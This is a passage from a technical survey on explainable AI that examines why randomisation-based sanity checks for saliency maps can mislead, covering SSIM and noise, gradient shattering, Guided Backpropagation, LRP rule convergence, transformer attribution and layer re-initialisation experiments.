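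Adebayo and colleagues answered that a picture usually cannot show this property, and that leaving it out doesn't affect how people perceive the picture. The shrinking sum is weak evidence in any case, because the new weights were small enough to shrink the logits, and with them the sum of the scores. The weights came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A common rule, due to He and colleagues, keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer by using a variance of $2/N$ for a layer with $N$ inputs. For the 1,024 inputs of the last layer in the MNIST network of *Sanity Checks*, the rule gives a standard deviation of 0.044, more than four times as large.

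Neither side tested its claim on people. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people who use explanations of images look at the pictures, not the numbers, and that careful visualisation needs more work. Someone who sees only an absolute-value heatmap of a digit may well be unable to tell a trained network from a random one. A program that uses the signed scores does not have this problem. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some measures separated maps that looked very similar.

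### Why SSIM rewards noise

The shared zeros make a method look less sensitive to the weights than it is. Noise has the opposite effect. Let $A$ and $B$ be patches at the same place in two maps, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$. Their structural similarity is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{C_1+2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

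The left factor compares the average scores, and the right factor compares the patterns. The constants prevent division by values near zero. For scores between 0 and 1, the usual choices are $C_1=0.01^2$ and $C_2=0.03^2$. Identical patches have an SSIM of 1.

A randomisation test treats a low SSIM as good, so Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, asked which maps get the lowest. Their Theorem 1 holds the means fixed and considers maps whose covariance is not negative. Among these, the absolute value of the expected SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

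$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

The covariance appears only in the numerator of the right factor, so setting it to zero minimises that factor. The left factor is at most 1 in absolute value, because $2|\mu_A\mu_B|\le\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2$. If both variances are 0.05, the bound is $0.0009/0.1009$, or about 0.009. A program that ignores the network and fills each map with random numbers reaches this value on every image, so it passes the test with almost the best possible score.

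The theorem excludes negative covariances, which can push SSIM below zero and arise only when one map is partly a negative of the other. Binder and colleagues point out that noise still gets a very small score when these cases are included.

Other measures have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues prove that the Spearman correlation is also lowest for unrelated maps, among maps whose ranks do not have a negative covariance. They also consider the mean squared difference between two maps, each scaled to a mean square of 1. For maps with an average score near zero, this distance is 2 minus twice the correlation, so pure noise gives 2. They randomised three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) from the output layer down, using 1,000 ImageNet images, and found values close to 2 for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, which they regard as a possible sign of noise. However,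 the distance alone cannot confirm this, because a noise-free method would also give 2 if randomisation had completely changed its map.

Some later papers have responded by dropping SSIM. *Playing the Network Backward* cites Binder and colleagues as its reason for reporting only the absolute Spearman correlation and HOG. The stated concern, that input structure and activation sizes can survive randomisation and keep the similarity high, applies equally to these two measures.

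Noise can distort comparisons between methods. Suppose two maps of the same image consist of a common structure with variance 1, which survives randomisation, plus independent noise with variance $v$. Their correlation is $1/(1+v)$. A method with $v=1$ scores 0.5, and a method with $v=9$ scores 0.1. The same structure survives in both, but the noisier method appears far more sensitive to the weights. Binder and colleagues conclude that the score can only show whether randomisation has an effect, and that researchers should not rank methods by it. In the 2023 conference version, they add that tuning a method's settings to improve the score may lead to a noisier method.

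### Gradient shattering

Binder and colleagues suspect gradient methods in particular because of gradient shattering. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this effect in untrained ReLU networks that take one number as input and output one number, with 200 units in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values between -2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients, and a plot of the gradients resembled a random walk. With 24 layers, the plot resembled white noise, so the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

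The cause is the way ReLU units switch on and off. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active. The gradients at two inputs are correlated only through paths that are active for both. In an untrained network, a given input typically activates half of the units in a layer, and two given inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Each layer therefore halves the proportion of active paths that the two inputs share. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, with weights of variance $2/N$, the correlation between the two gradients after $L$ layers is

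$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

After ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections slow the decline because they let a signal bypass the units in a block. With skip connections alone, the correlation is $(3/4)^L$. It falls only in proportion to $1/(\beta\sqrt L)$ if the network also rescales activations to a standard size (batch normalisation) and multiplies the computed part of every block by a factor $\beta$. For 100 layers, the paper's model predicts a correlation of 0.7 with $\beta=0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta=1$.

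These results compare one network's gradients at different inputs, while a heatmap shows the gradient for many pixels at one input. They are still relevant to heatmaps, because if a tiny change to the image can produce a very different gradient, much of the detail in any single map is an arbitrary result of the exact pixel values. This detail lowers the similarity between two maps even when neither map depends much on what the network learned.

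It is less clear how strongly this affects trained networks, because the proofs cover only untrained ones and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. But in a randomisation test, one of the two maps comes from a network with random weights, and one noisy map is enough to bring the covariance close to zero. If all the weights are random, a low similarity may be correct. The noise is more misleading when only the upper layers are random, because the maps should then still have something in common.

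In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) measured how much noise contributes to the differences between methods. They averaged the maps from 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, this strongly raised the SSIM of gradient methods but hardly changed that of Guided Backpropagation and a version of LRP. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Using up to 300 noisy copies made little further difference. Noise had made the gradient methods look better than they were, as Binder and colleagues had argued, but averaging it out closed only about a tenth of the gap. Most of the gap must have another cause, possibly real differences in how much the methods depend on the weights.

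### Scaling the maps and drawing the new weights

Multiplying a map by a positive constant leaves its Spearman correlation with another map unchanged, but can change SSIM and squared differences. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map to lie between -1 and 1. Binder and colleagues object to scaling by the largest score because it depends on a single pixel and, for normally distributed scores, grows with the number of pixels. They divide instead by the root mean square, which uses every pixel. They prefer this to the standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's average rather than from zero, the score that means "no contribution".

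If one extreme pixel sets the scale and squeezes the other scores together, so that their variance is 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the SSIM bound for unrelated maps rises from 0.009 to 0.82 (with $C_2=0.0009$). Where both maps are faint and average close to zero, the constants dominate the formula and the SSIM approaches 1, similar to the effect of shared zeros in the ranking. These faint regions probably contributed to the high SSIM values in *Sanity Checks*, which Adebayo and colleagues computed from signed scores.

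The new weights also differ between studies. *Sanity Checks* drew them from a truncated normal distribution, while Binder and colleagues used He's rule. Wang and colleagues mention shuffling the trained weights within a layer, which preserves their typical size but destroys their arrangement. Other studies add noise to the trained weights. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, does this and compares the maps by Spearman correlation. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) adds noise drawn from $\mathcal N(0,0.5)$ to a varying number of the weights in the convolutional layers.

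In a plain ReLU network without biases, the size of the new weights does not affect the ranking, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies the whole gradient by that constant. With skip connections, size matters a lot, because a block with very small random weights passes the signal almost unchanged, while one with large random weights adds output that overwhelms it. The effect of added noise also depends on its size relative to the existing weights. For $3\times3$ filters over 64 input channels, He's rule gives a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the trained weights are of similar size, noise from $\mathcal N(0,0.5)$ overwhelms the weights it is added to, while noise a hundred times smaller leaves the network mostly unchanged.

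### What a test has to report

Researchers have not settled on one measure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, allows SSIM, correlation or any other suitable similarity measure. Even closely related measures can give different results. Jeanneret and colleagues found their maps more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. A similarity of 0.42 therefore cannot be interpreted unless the reader knows how it was calculated. On MNIST, unrelated maps have a similarity of 0.42 when one compares the absolute scores of the non-black pixels. If the scores were signed, with positive and negative about equally common, 0.42 would mean that much of the original map remained.

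A paper should state which similarity measure it used, whether it kept the signs, how it scaled the maps and which inputs score zero by construction. It should also give the distribution from which it drew the new weights and list the other trained values it replaced, such as biases and the variables that normalise activations.

To interpret a similarity score after randomisation, the reader needs two reference values, computed with the same measure on the same images. One is the similarity between the maps of two independently randomised networks, which the weather study in the previous section measured. For gradient times input, this can be estimated with little computation by multiplying the image by each of two random vectors and comparing the results. The other is the similarity between the trained network's maps for an image and for a slightly noisy copy of it. If this second value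 is only 0.3, a similarity of 0.2 after randomisation is little evidence that the explanation depends on the weights.

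## Mathematical reasons why some explanations ignore the weights

A similarity score after randomisation cannot show why a map stayed the same. For several methods, researchers have worked out the reason from the rule that passes the signal back through the network. Their derivations need no similarity measure, but they make assumptions about the network, and some hold only for random weights.

### Edges from a random filter

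Adebayo and colleagues describe a one-layer network that adds up the ReLU outputs of a single filter. Its gradient map can show edges even if the network has not been trained.

Suppose the brightness in a long row of pixels jumps from 1 to 5. A random filter multiplies each pixel's left neighbour by 0.6, the pixel itself by -0.9 and the right neighbour by 0.2, then adds the results. Where the brightness is constant, the response is -0.1 times the brightness, so the units are off and the gradient is zero. Only the unit just before the jump is on, with a response of $0.6-0.9+0.2\times5=0.7$. The gradient is 0.6, -0.9 and 0.2 at this unit's three input pixels and zero everywhere else, so the gradient map marks the edge with a copy of the random filter.

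An edge does not appear in the gradient map unless it switches a unit on or off. The filter $(-0.3,\,0.8,\,0.1)$ responds positively along the whole row, so the gradient is 0.6 at every pixel and the map is blank.

Reversing the sign of every weight in a filter gives a gradient map with the same pattern. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$, the outputs of the two networks differ by the sum of the filter's responses. Away from the border, this shifts every gradient score by the same constant (0.1 in the first example). The signed rank correlation between the two maps is exactly 1. The gradient is still correct because both networks respond to the same edges and differ only in how they respond to overall brightness.

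The analysis covers one filter without a bias and an output that weights all positions equally. Every ReLU therefore receives a signal of 1 on the backward pass. Because this signal is positive, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient give the same map. They differ once the output layer has both positive and negative weights, as in a classifier.

### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

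Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a random network with such an output layer. It has $N$ filters $w^{(i)}$ with $p$ weights each, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. If $y^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th patch of the image, the logit of class $c$ is

$$S_c(x)=\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_j V_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w^{(i)}\cdot y^{(j)}\big)$$

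All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. On the backward pass, patch $j$ receives

$$\sum_{i=1}^N h(V_{ij})\,a_{ij}\,w^{(i)}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if filter $i$ responds positively to the patch and 0 otherwise. For the gradient, $h(V)=V$. Guided Backpropagation applies a second ReLU on the way back, so $h(V)=\mathrm{ReLU}(V)$. The map is the sum of all these patches, each put back in its place.

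A filter contributes only if $w^{(i)}\cdot y^{(j)}>0$, so every contributing filter points partly in the direction of the patch. At right angles to the patch, the filters' components are as often positive as negative and cancel out in the average. Along the patch they cannot cancel, because they are all positive. The average of $a_{ij}w^{(i)}$ is therefore a scaled copy of the patch:

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y^{(j)}}{\|y^{(j)}\|}$$

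Guided Backpropagation multiplies each filter by $\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij})$, which is never negative and averages $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The copies of the patch therefore add up, and the map is approximately the input image whichever class is being explained. The gradient multiplies the same filters by $V_{ij}$ itself, which can be positive or negative. Half of the contributions point towards the patch and half away from it, so they average to zero, leaving only noise. This noise grows with $\sqrt N$, while the image in Guided Backpropagation grows with $N$.

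The recovery is not exact even with unlimited filters. The formula scales every patch to the same length, and the theorem assumes that all patches already have the same length. Patches in a real photograph differ in length, so the map shows the image with its local brightness evened out.

In the published proof, the variance of the gradient's noise also depends slightly on the image, but only because of a small error. The proof keeps an inactive filter's component perpendicular to the patch, when the filter should contribute zero. Correcting this removes the dependence and slightly strengthens the conclusion that the gradient gives noise.

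### How many filters the recovery needs

The average of $N$ random vectors with $p$ entries has a squared error of order $p/N$. To bring the error below $\epsilon$, the network needs about

$$N\approx\frac{p}{\epsilon^2}$$

filters. A $3\times3$ filter over three colour channels has $p=27$, so an error of 0.1 takes about 2,700 filters. Nie and colleagues give the order of magnitude as $10^3$ and treat it as an upper bound. In a fully connected layer, each unit sees the whole picture. For an image of $224\times224$ pixels in three colours, $p$ is 150,528, and the same error would take about 15 million units.

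Their experiments with a picture of a tabby cat are consistent with this. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, Guided Backpropagation showed the cat, while the gradient gave noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, both methods gave noise. Even on a smaller $64\times64$-pixel picture, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units produced a worse image than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

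The estimate $p/\epsilon^2$ does not predict this last result, since $p/N$ is 0.18 for the fully connected network and 2.3 for the convolutional one, whose filters measure $7\times7\times3$. Overlap between patches probably explains the discrepancy. The filters move in steps of two pixels, so each pixel lies in about twelve patches, and summing over the patches averages out more of the noise.

He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, found the same two conditions for a different computation. They passed an image forward through a random convolutional network and averaged the filters' outputs at the end. As the number of filters grows, each output pixel becomes proportional to the length, as a vector, of the image patch it is computed from, which produces a blurred copy of the image. With one layer of $N$ random filters, the angle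 between the output and this limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. Larger filters make the copy worse because they mix pixels that have less in common.

### Pooling, depth and trained weights

Real networks usually contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the largest value usually comes from a unit that is on. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation already exclude units that are off, so pooling hardly affects them, but it changes DeconvNet, an older method that passes back every positive signal whether or not the unit was on. Without pooling, DeconvNet gives noise in the three-layer network because half of the filters it uses do not respond to the patch. Adding max-pooling removes most of those filters, and DeconvNet then returns the image too, with texture-like flaws where pooling drops an active unit.

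In a deeper random network, the signal reaching the first layer from above takes the place of $V$. Nie and colleagues show that this signal is again approximately normal with mean zero if the layers are so wide that a single weight barely affects whether a unit is on. Randomising the upper layers therefore replaces one set of random numbers with another, which Guided Backpropagation averages over as before. In a random VGG-16, its map reproduced every fine detail of the picture.

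There is no comparable theorem for trained weights. Trained filters concentrate on certain patterns, such as edges, and patches without these patterns activate none of them. Nie and colleagues conclude that the trained convolutional layers determine which patches appear in the map, so the recovery is only partial. To explain why the dense layers above do not affect this selection, they point out that the weights into any two units of the first dense layer have very similar histograms. This argument is weak because two units can have identical weight histograms and still give high weights to entirely different inputs.

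Their experiments support the conclusion better. They loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the rest random. As they loaded more trained convolutional layers, the maps of Guided Backpropagation lost more of the background, but loading layers beyond the first one in the fifth convolutional block made almost no difference. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes were also far closer together for Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet than for the gradient.

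Another test used an image of a panda with a tiny change that made the network classify it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. This is weaker evidence, because the gradient of a deep network can change sharply after a tiny change to the image even if the label stays the same.

When Nie and colleagues randomised only the lowest layer, the Guided Backpropagation map became blurry. This conflicts with *Sanity Checks*, where the map persisted after every layer was randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) explain the conflict in *When Explanations Lie*. They confirmed that a bug in the earlier code kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers changed. In a trained network, Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on the lower layers but not the upper ones.

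### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues were mainly interested in rules that pass back only positive relevance. LRP's $z^+$-rule is the standard example, and two related methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop, use it as well. With $z_{ji}$ again the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ times the activation of unit $i$, the rule is

$$r^{(l)}=Z_l^+\,r^{(l+1)},\qquad (Z_l^+)_{ij}=\frac{\max(z_{ji},0)}{\sum_{i'}\max(z_{ji'},0)}$$

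Each entry of $Z_l^+$ is the share of unit $j$'s relevance that goes to unit $i$. No entry is negative, and each column sums to 1. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the rule, unlike the $\epsilon$-rule, ignores evidence against the class. Across a whole network, the rule multiplies the relevance at the top by the product $Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_m^+$.

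Theorem 1 of the paper states that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix if the sequence converges to a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. The columns of a rank-1 matrix are all multiples of a single vector $q$, so the matrix turns any relevance vector $v$ into $tq$, where $t$ is a number. The upper layers can then change only $t$, the overall scale and sign of the map.

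The proof uses the angles between the columns. Each column of the new product is a sum of the old columns with non-negative coefficients, so it lies inside the cone that they span. The widest angle in the cone therefore cannot grow, and under the theorem's conditions it shrinks to zero.

Suppose every layer has the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is the map that results if all the relevance starts at the first unit, and the second column the map if it all starts at the second. The gap between their entries shrinks by a factor of 0.3 per layer:

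| Layers | All relevance starts at unit 1 | All relevance starts at unit 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7000, 0.3000) | (0.4000, 0.6000) | 0.3000 |
| 2 | (0.6100, 0.3900) | (0.5200, 0.4800) | 0.0900 |
| 3 | (0.5830, 0.4170) | (0.5560, 0.4440) | 0.0270 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

After five layers, a user could not tell from the map which of the two units it explained. If the relevance at the top sums to a negative number, the map keeps its shape but changes sign. Sixt and colleagues saw this when they randomised the last layer, so they compared the original map with both the new map and its inverted version, and used the higher SSIM.

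The direction $q$ depends on the image and the lower layers. Randomising the upper layers does not change the activations below them, so $q$ stays the same. Cascading randomisation from the top therefore changes the map only once it reaches layers that affect $q$.

Negative entries can reverse the process. The columns of

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&-0.5\\-0.4&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

also sum to 1, but the gap between them grows by a factor of 1.9 per layer and reaches about 25 after five. The upper layers keep their influence on the map. The same growth also amplifies small differences between units, which may be one reason why maps from signed rules look noisier.

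The theorem does not give a rate of convergence, and a real network has a limited number of layers. If each unit passed nearly all its relevance to a single unit below, so that each layer's matrix had columns $(0.99,\,0.01)$ and $(0.02,\,0.98)$, corresponding entries of the product's two columns would still differ by 0.61 after sixteen layers. Convolutional layers mix relevance only between neighbouring positions. With $1\times1$ filters, different positions never mix, so the columns for different positions stay at right angles and convergence happens separately at each position. Sixt and colleagues simulated random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating its filters as $1\times1$, and found that the columns became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications.

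### Measuring convergence in trained networks

To find out how far convergence goes in practice, Sixt and colleagues defined cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance at a layer $k$ with a random vector $v_1$, passed it down to a lower layer $l$ by the method's own rule, and did the same with a second random vector $v_2$. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two results:

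$$\frac{r_l(v_1)\cdot r_l(v_2)}{\|r_l(v_1)\|\,\|r_l(v_2)\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that both vectors produced the same map up to scale. For the example matrix $A$ and starting vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the cosine is 0 at the top, 0.84 after one layer and 0.99999 after five. The measure randomises the relevance instead of the weights, so the network and its activations don't change.

They used five random vectors for each of 200 images on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The median cosine rose to at least 0.99 for almost all methods that modify the backward pass, including Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and the $z^+$-rule. Even in a six-layer network trained on small colour images, it exceeded 0.999999 for the $z^+$-rule. LRP's basic rule, which is the $\epsilon$-rule without the $\epsilon$, did not converge. This was expected because the rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks.

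The randomisation test split the methods in the same way. The converging methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even after convolutional layers were randomised. They also gave nearly the same map for the correct class and a random one, whereas the SSIM between these two maps was 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In one picture with a cat and a dog, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Noise may have lowered some SSIM values for the other methods, but it cannot explain why the cosine approaches 1 for the converging methods.

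Of the modified methods, only DeepLIFT did not converge. It explains the difference between the network's output for an image and its output for a reference input, such as a blurred copy. Like the $z^+$-rule, it treats positive and negative contributions separately, but its rule for linear layers lets them mix. Negative relevance in one layer can become positive relevance in the layer below by passing through a negative weight.

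Sixt and colleagues tested whether this mixing was the reason by removing it, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The ablated version was among the fastest methods to converge on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, numerical instability spoiled its values in the lowest layers. The VGG-16 result is good evidence for the proposed cause because the two versions differ in a single rule.

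The theorem does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, because that method applies a ReLU to the backward signal itself, so its backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices. For PatternAttribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns estimated from data, the evidence is only empirical and comes from a single set of patterns.

### What other LRP rules change

LRP is a family of rules, and the theorem condemns only those with non-negative matrices. One alternative is the $\alpha\beta$-rule, which separates positive and negative contributions and combines them as

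$$r^{(l)}=(\alpha Z_l^+-\beta Z_l^-)\,r^{(l+1)},\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

where $Z_l^-$ holds the shares of the negative contributions. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, this is the $z^+$-rule. The usual choice, $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, has negative entries and still converged on both networks. With $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier. Having some negative entries is therefore not enough.

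Another weakness of the $\alpha\beta$-rule is that it conserves relevance only if every unit receives both positive and negative contributions, as *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) shows. In the paper's example, a unit with relevance 12 receives only positive contributions and passes down 24, so the inputs receive a total of 18 instead of 6.

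The $\gamma$-rule strengthens positive contributions by a factor set by $\gamma$ but keeps the negative ones. It equals the basic rule at $\gamma=0$ and approaches the $z^+$-rule for very large $\gamma$. According to *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026), the columns of the $\gamma$-rule's matrices sum to 1, as in the two examples above, while those of the $\epsilon$-rule's matrices do not. But $A$ and $B$ have the same column sums, so conserving relevance neither causes nor prevents convergence.

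Many users of LRP apply different rules to different layers, commonly the basic rule or the $\epsilon$-rule for the dense layers at the top and the $\alpha\beta$-rule for the convolutional layers below. Sixt and colleagues tested this mixture on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On VGG-16, randomising the upper layers changed only how strongly each region of the image was highlighted. The fine detail within each region stayed the same, because convergence began at the layers that used the $\alpha\beta$-rule. On ResNet-50, the mixture did not help. The network's last convolutional maps measure only $7\times7$, so a few $3\times3$ filters are enough to mix all the positions.

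Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, then subtracts the second from the first. In the worked example, the difference after five layers is $(0.0024,\,-0.0024)$, which becomes a clear picture once software scales it to full brightness. Some information from the upper layers therefore remains after convergence, but the subtraction recovers very little of it, because with two units the difference is always a multiple of $(1,\,-1)$. Sixt and colleagues consider the underlying problem unsolved.

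Other tests of the rules give mixed results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that mixtures reflect a network's behaviour better than any single rule, but in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024), a mixture of the $\epsilon$-rule and the $z^+$-rule performed about as well as the $\epsilon$-rule alone. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) tested the rules on graphs where the correct answer was known. Where the signal had a clear structure, the $\epsilon$-rule and the $\gamma$-rule always ranked a correct node first, while the $\alpha\beta$-rule and the $z^+$-rule did so in only about 60 to 64 per cent of cases in the weaker settings. When the signal was very sparse, all the rules ranked a correct node first in only 27 to 33 per cent of cases.

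A map that ignores the upper layers can still be useful. Sixt and colleagues cite brain scans, where local features are enough to recognise Alzheimer's disease and the image contains no competing object. LRP also does well in tests that cover up parts of the image. But a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another needs a rule that keeps the upper layers' influence.

### LRP in transformers

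In language models, the linear layers often use a signed rule. For example, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) applies the basic rule to them. With a signed rule, the matrices have negative entries, so Theorem 1 does not predict convergence. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) notes a drawback of one signed rule, the $\epsilon$-rule, which can give noisy scores, especially where $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator.

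Attention weights come from a softmax, a function that turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. An explanation that only multiplied the attention matrices of successive layers would therefore use no negative numbers, so the argument of Sixt and colleagues would apply to it. LRP avoids this by also following the values that attention mixes, which can be positive or negative.

The existing rules differ in how they handle the attention shares. *Playing the Network Backward* describes two methods, conservative propagation and DAVE, that treat the shares as fixed numbers and send relevance only through the values. The weights that produce the shares still affect the map, because different weights give different shares, but the map assigns no credit for how the network computed them. A third method, AttnLRP, does assign this credit by also sending relevance back through the softmax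 to the parts of the network that computed the shares, using a linear approximation to the softmax. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) warns that such approximations can introduce errors where activations interact nonlinearly.

A transformer's explanation can also leave out position. Many transformers add a vector to each word or image patch to encode its place in the sequence. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that an explanation does not conserve relevance if it discards the share belonging to these vectors. If the vectors were set by training, such an explanation also omits part of what the network learned.

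Two recent papers report good results from LRP with rules chosen for each type of layer. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP to find which internal components of a language model produce a given behaviour, and its scores reflected the components' effects better than a standard gradient approximation did. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared explanation methods on three models of gene activity by masking the genes that each method ranked highest, and LRP did best on all three. However, the combination of LRP rules for each model had been chosen using the same evaluation, which gave LRP an advantage.

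## Measurements of what networks retain when their weights are randomised

Even if a method uses the upper layers, its explanations can stay the same because the partly randomised network still responds to the image much as it did before. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to measure the network itself.

Randomising the top three layers of a 16-layer network leaves the trained weights of the 13 layers below unchanged, so those layers still compute the same features from the same image. The three randomised layers may also retain some trained information if the procedure preserves it, for instance by shuffling the old weights instead of drawing new ones. The architectural prior, which does not depend on training, also makes the partly randomised network resemble the original.

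The effect of randomisation depends on which end of the network it starts from. If the bottom layer is randomised, the layers above receive inputs unlike any they had in training, so their features can disappear even though they keep their trained weights.

### Starting values and fresh values

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, compared two ways of erasing a single layer after training. Re-initialisation returns the layer to the random values it had before training. Re-randomisation draws fresh values from the same distribution. Every other layer keeps its trained weights, and the network is not retrained. They call a layer "ambient" if accuracy hardly falls when it is erased and "critical" if accuracy falls a lot.

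In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer's weights to their values before training did serious damage only in the first layer. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not predict whether the network could tolerate the reset. Wider networks tolerated it better, and networks trained on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs tolerated it less well.

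The starting values contain nothing learned, since they were set before the network processed any data, and they come from the same distribution as the fresh values. They differ only in that the rest of the network trained alongside them. When accuracy survives re-initialisation, the remaining knowledge must therefore be in the other layers, which have adapted to one particular set of random numbers.

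Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, repeated the experiment on 100 MNIST networks, each with five hidden layers of 512 units. Their average accuracy was 96.8 per cent. The last column of the table gives the Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of outputs remain after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible.

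| Layer erased | Accuracy with starting values (%) | Accuracy with fresh values (%) | Procrustes distance with fresh values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | 57.0 | 9.9 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 90.5 | 10.1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 94.9 | 10.3 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 95.1 | 9.8 | 0.34 |
| 6 (output) | 89.9 | 10.0 | 0.22 |

Randomising any one layer reduces accuracy to chance, but the Procrustes distance falls steadily as the randomised layer gets closer to the output. Randomising the output layer makes the network misclassify digits nine times out of ten, yet leaves its outputs arranged much as before. Images that had similar outputs in the trained network probably still do, but with the wrong labels. Chance accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network has lost its features.

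A harmless reset only approximately preserves the network's function, although the paper treats it as function-preserving. Even for layer 4, the reset network and the original gave the same answer on only 96.8 per cent of the test images.

### Networks with skip connections

Many residual blocks can have their weights replaced with fresh random values, or reset to their starting values, with little loss of performance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection dominates in these blocks. The exceptions are mostly the first blocks of each stage, where the signal changes size and so cannot pass through unchanged.

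For the other blocks, Zhang and colleagues report the average test error after returning one block to its starting values. They also trained networks in which all these blocks stayed at their starting values throughout, and networks without the blocks. The figures for ImageNet are:

| Network | Fully trained (%) | One block reset (%) | All these blocks left untrained (%) | All these blocks removed (%) |
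|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 32.8 | 33.8 | 36.0 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

Resetting a single block of ResNet-152 lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, but resetting the blocks together lowers it by almost ten. The paper concludes that the random blocks are needed to maintain accuracy on ImageNet, although this holds only for the two deeper networks. ResNet-50 is more accurate without the blocks than with untrained ones.

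Resetting several layers at once also does more damage than the single resets suggest. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually ambient layers of a network together, accuracy usually collapsed. By choosing the layers carefully, such as taking every other one, they could reset about half without this collapse. Cascading randomisation erases neighbouring layers together instead of spacing out the resets, so a layer's tolerance of a single reset is a poor guide to how well the network will perform in a cascade.

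Transformers also have skip connections, and Mason-Williams and colleagues found that re-randomising the weights of one layer often had little effect on a vision transformer or the language model GPT-2. A ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet was much more fragile, in line with the earlier finding that smaller residual networks tolerate less re-randomisation on ImageNet.

Mason-Williams and colleagues could compare both kinds of reset in Pythia-1B, a language model with public starting weights. The intact model predicted 47.7 per cent of the next tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. Returning one layer to its starting values reduced this to an average of 33.3 to 42.7 per cent, depending on the type of layer, and giving it fresh values reduced it to 32.2 to 42.4 per cent. The two resets differ by at most about one percentage point, with standard errors of similar size or larger, although the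 researchers call the difference meaningful. A layer's own starting values seem to have no special advantage in this model, unlike in the MNIST networks. The information that survives a reset probably reaches the output from other layers through skip connections.

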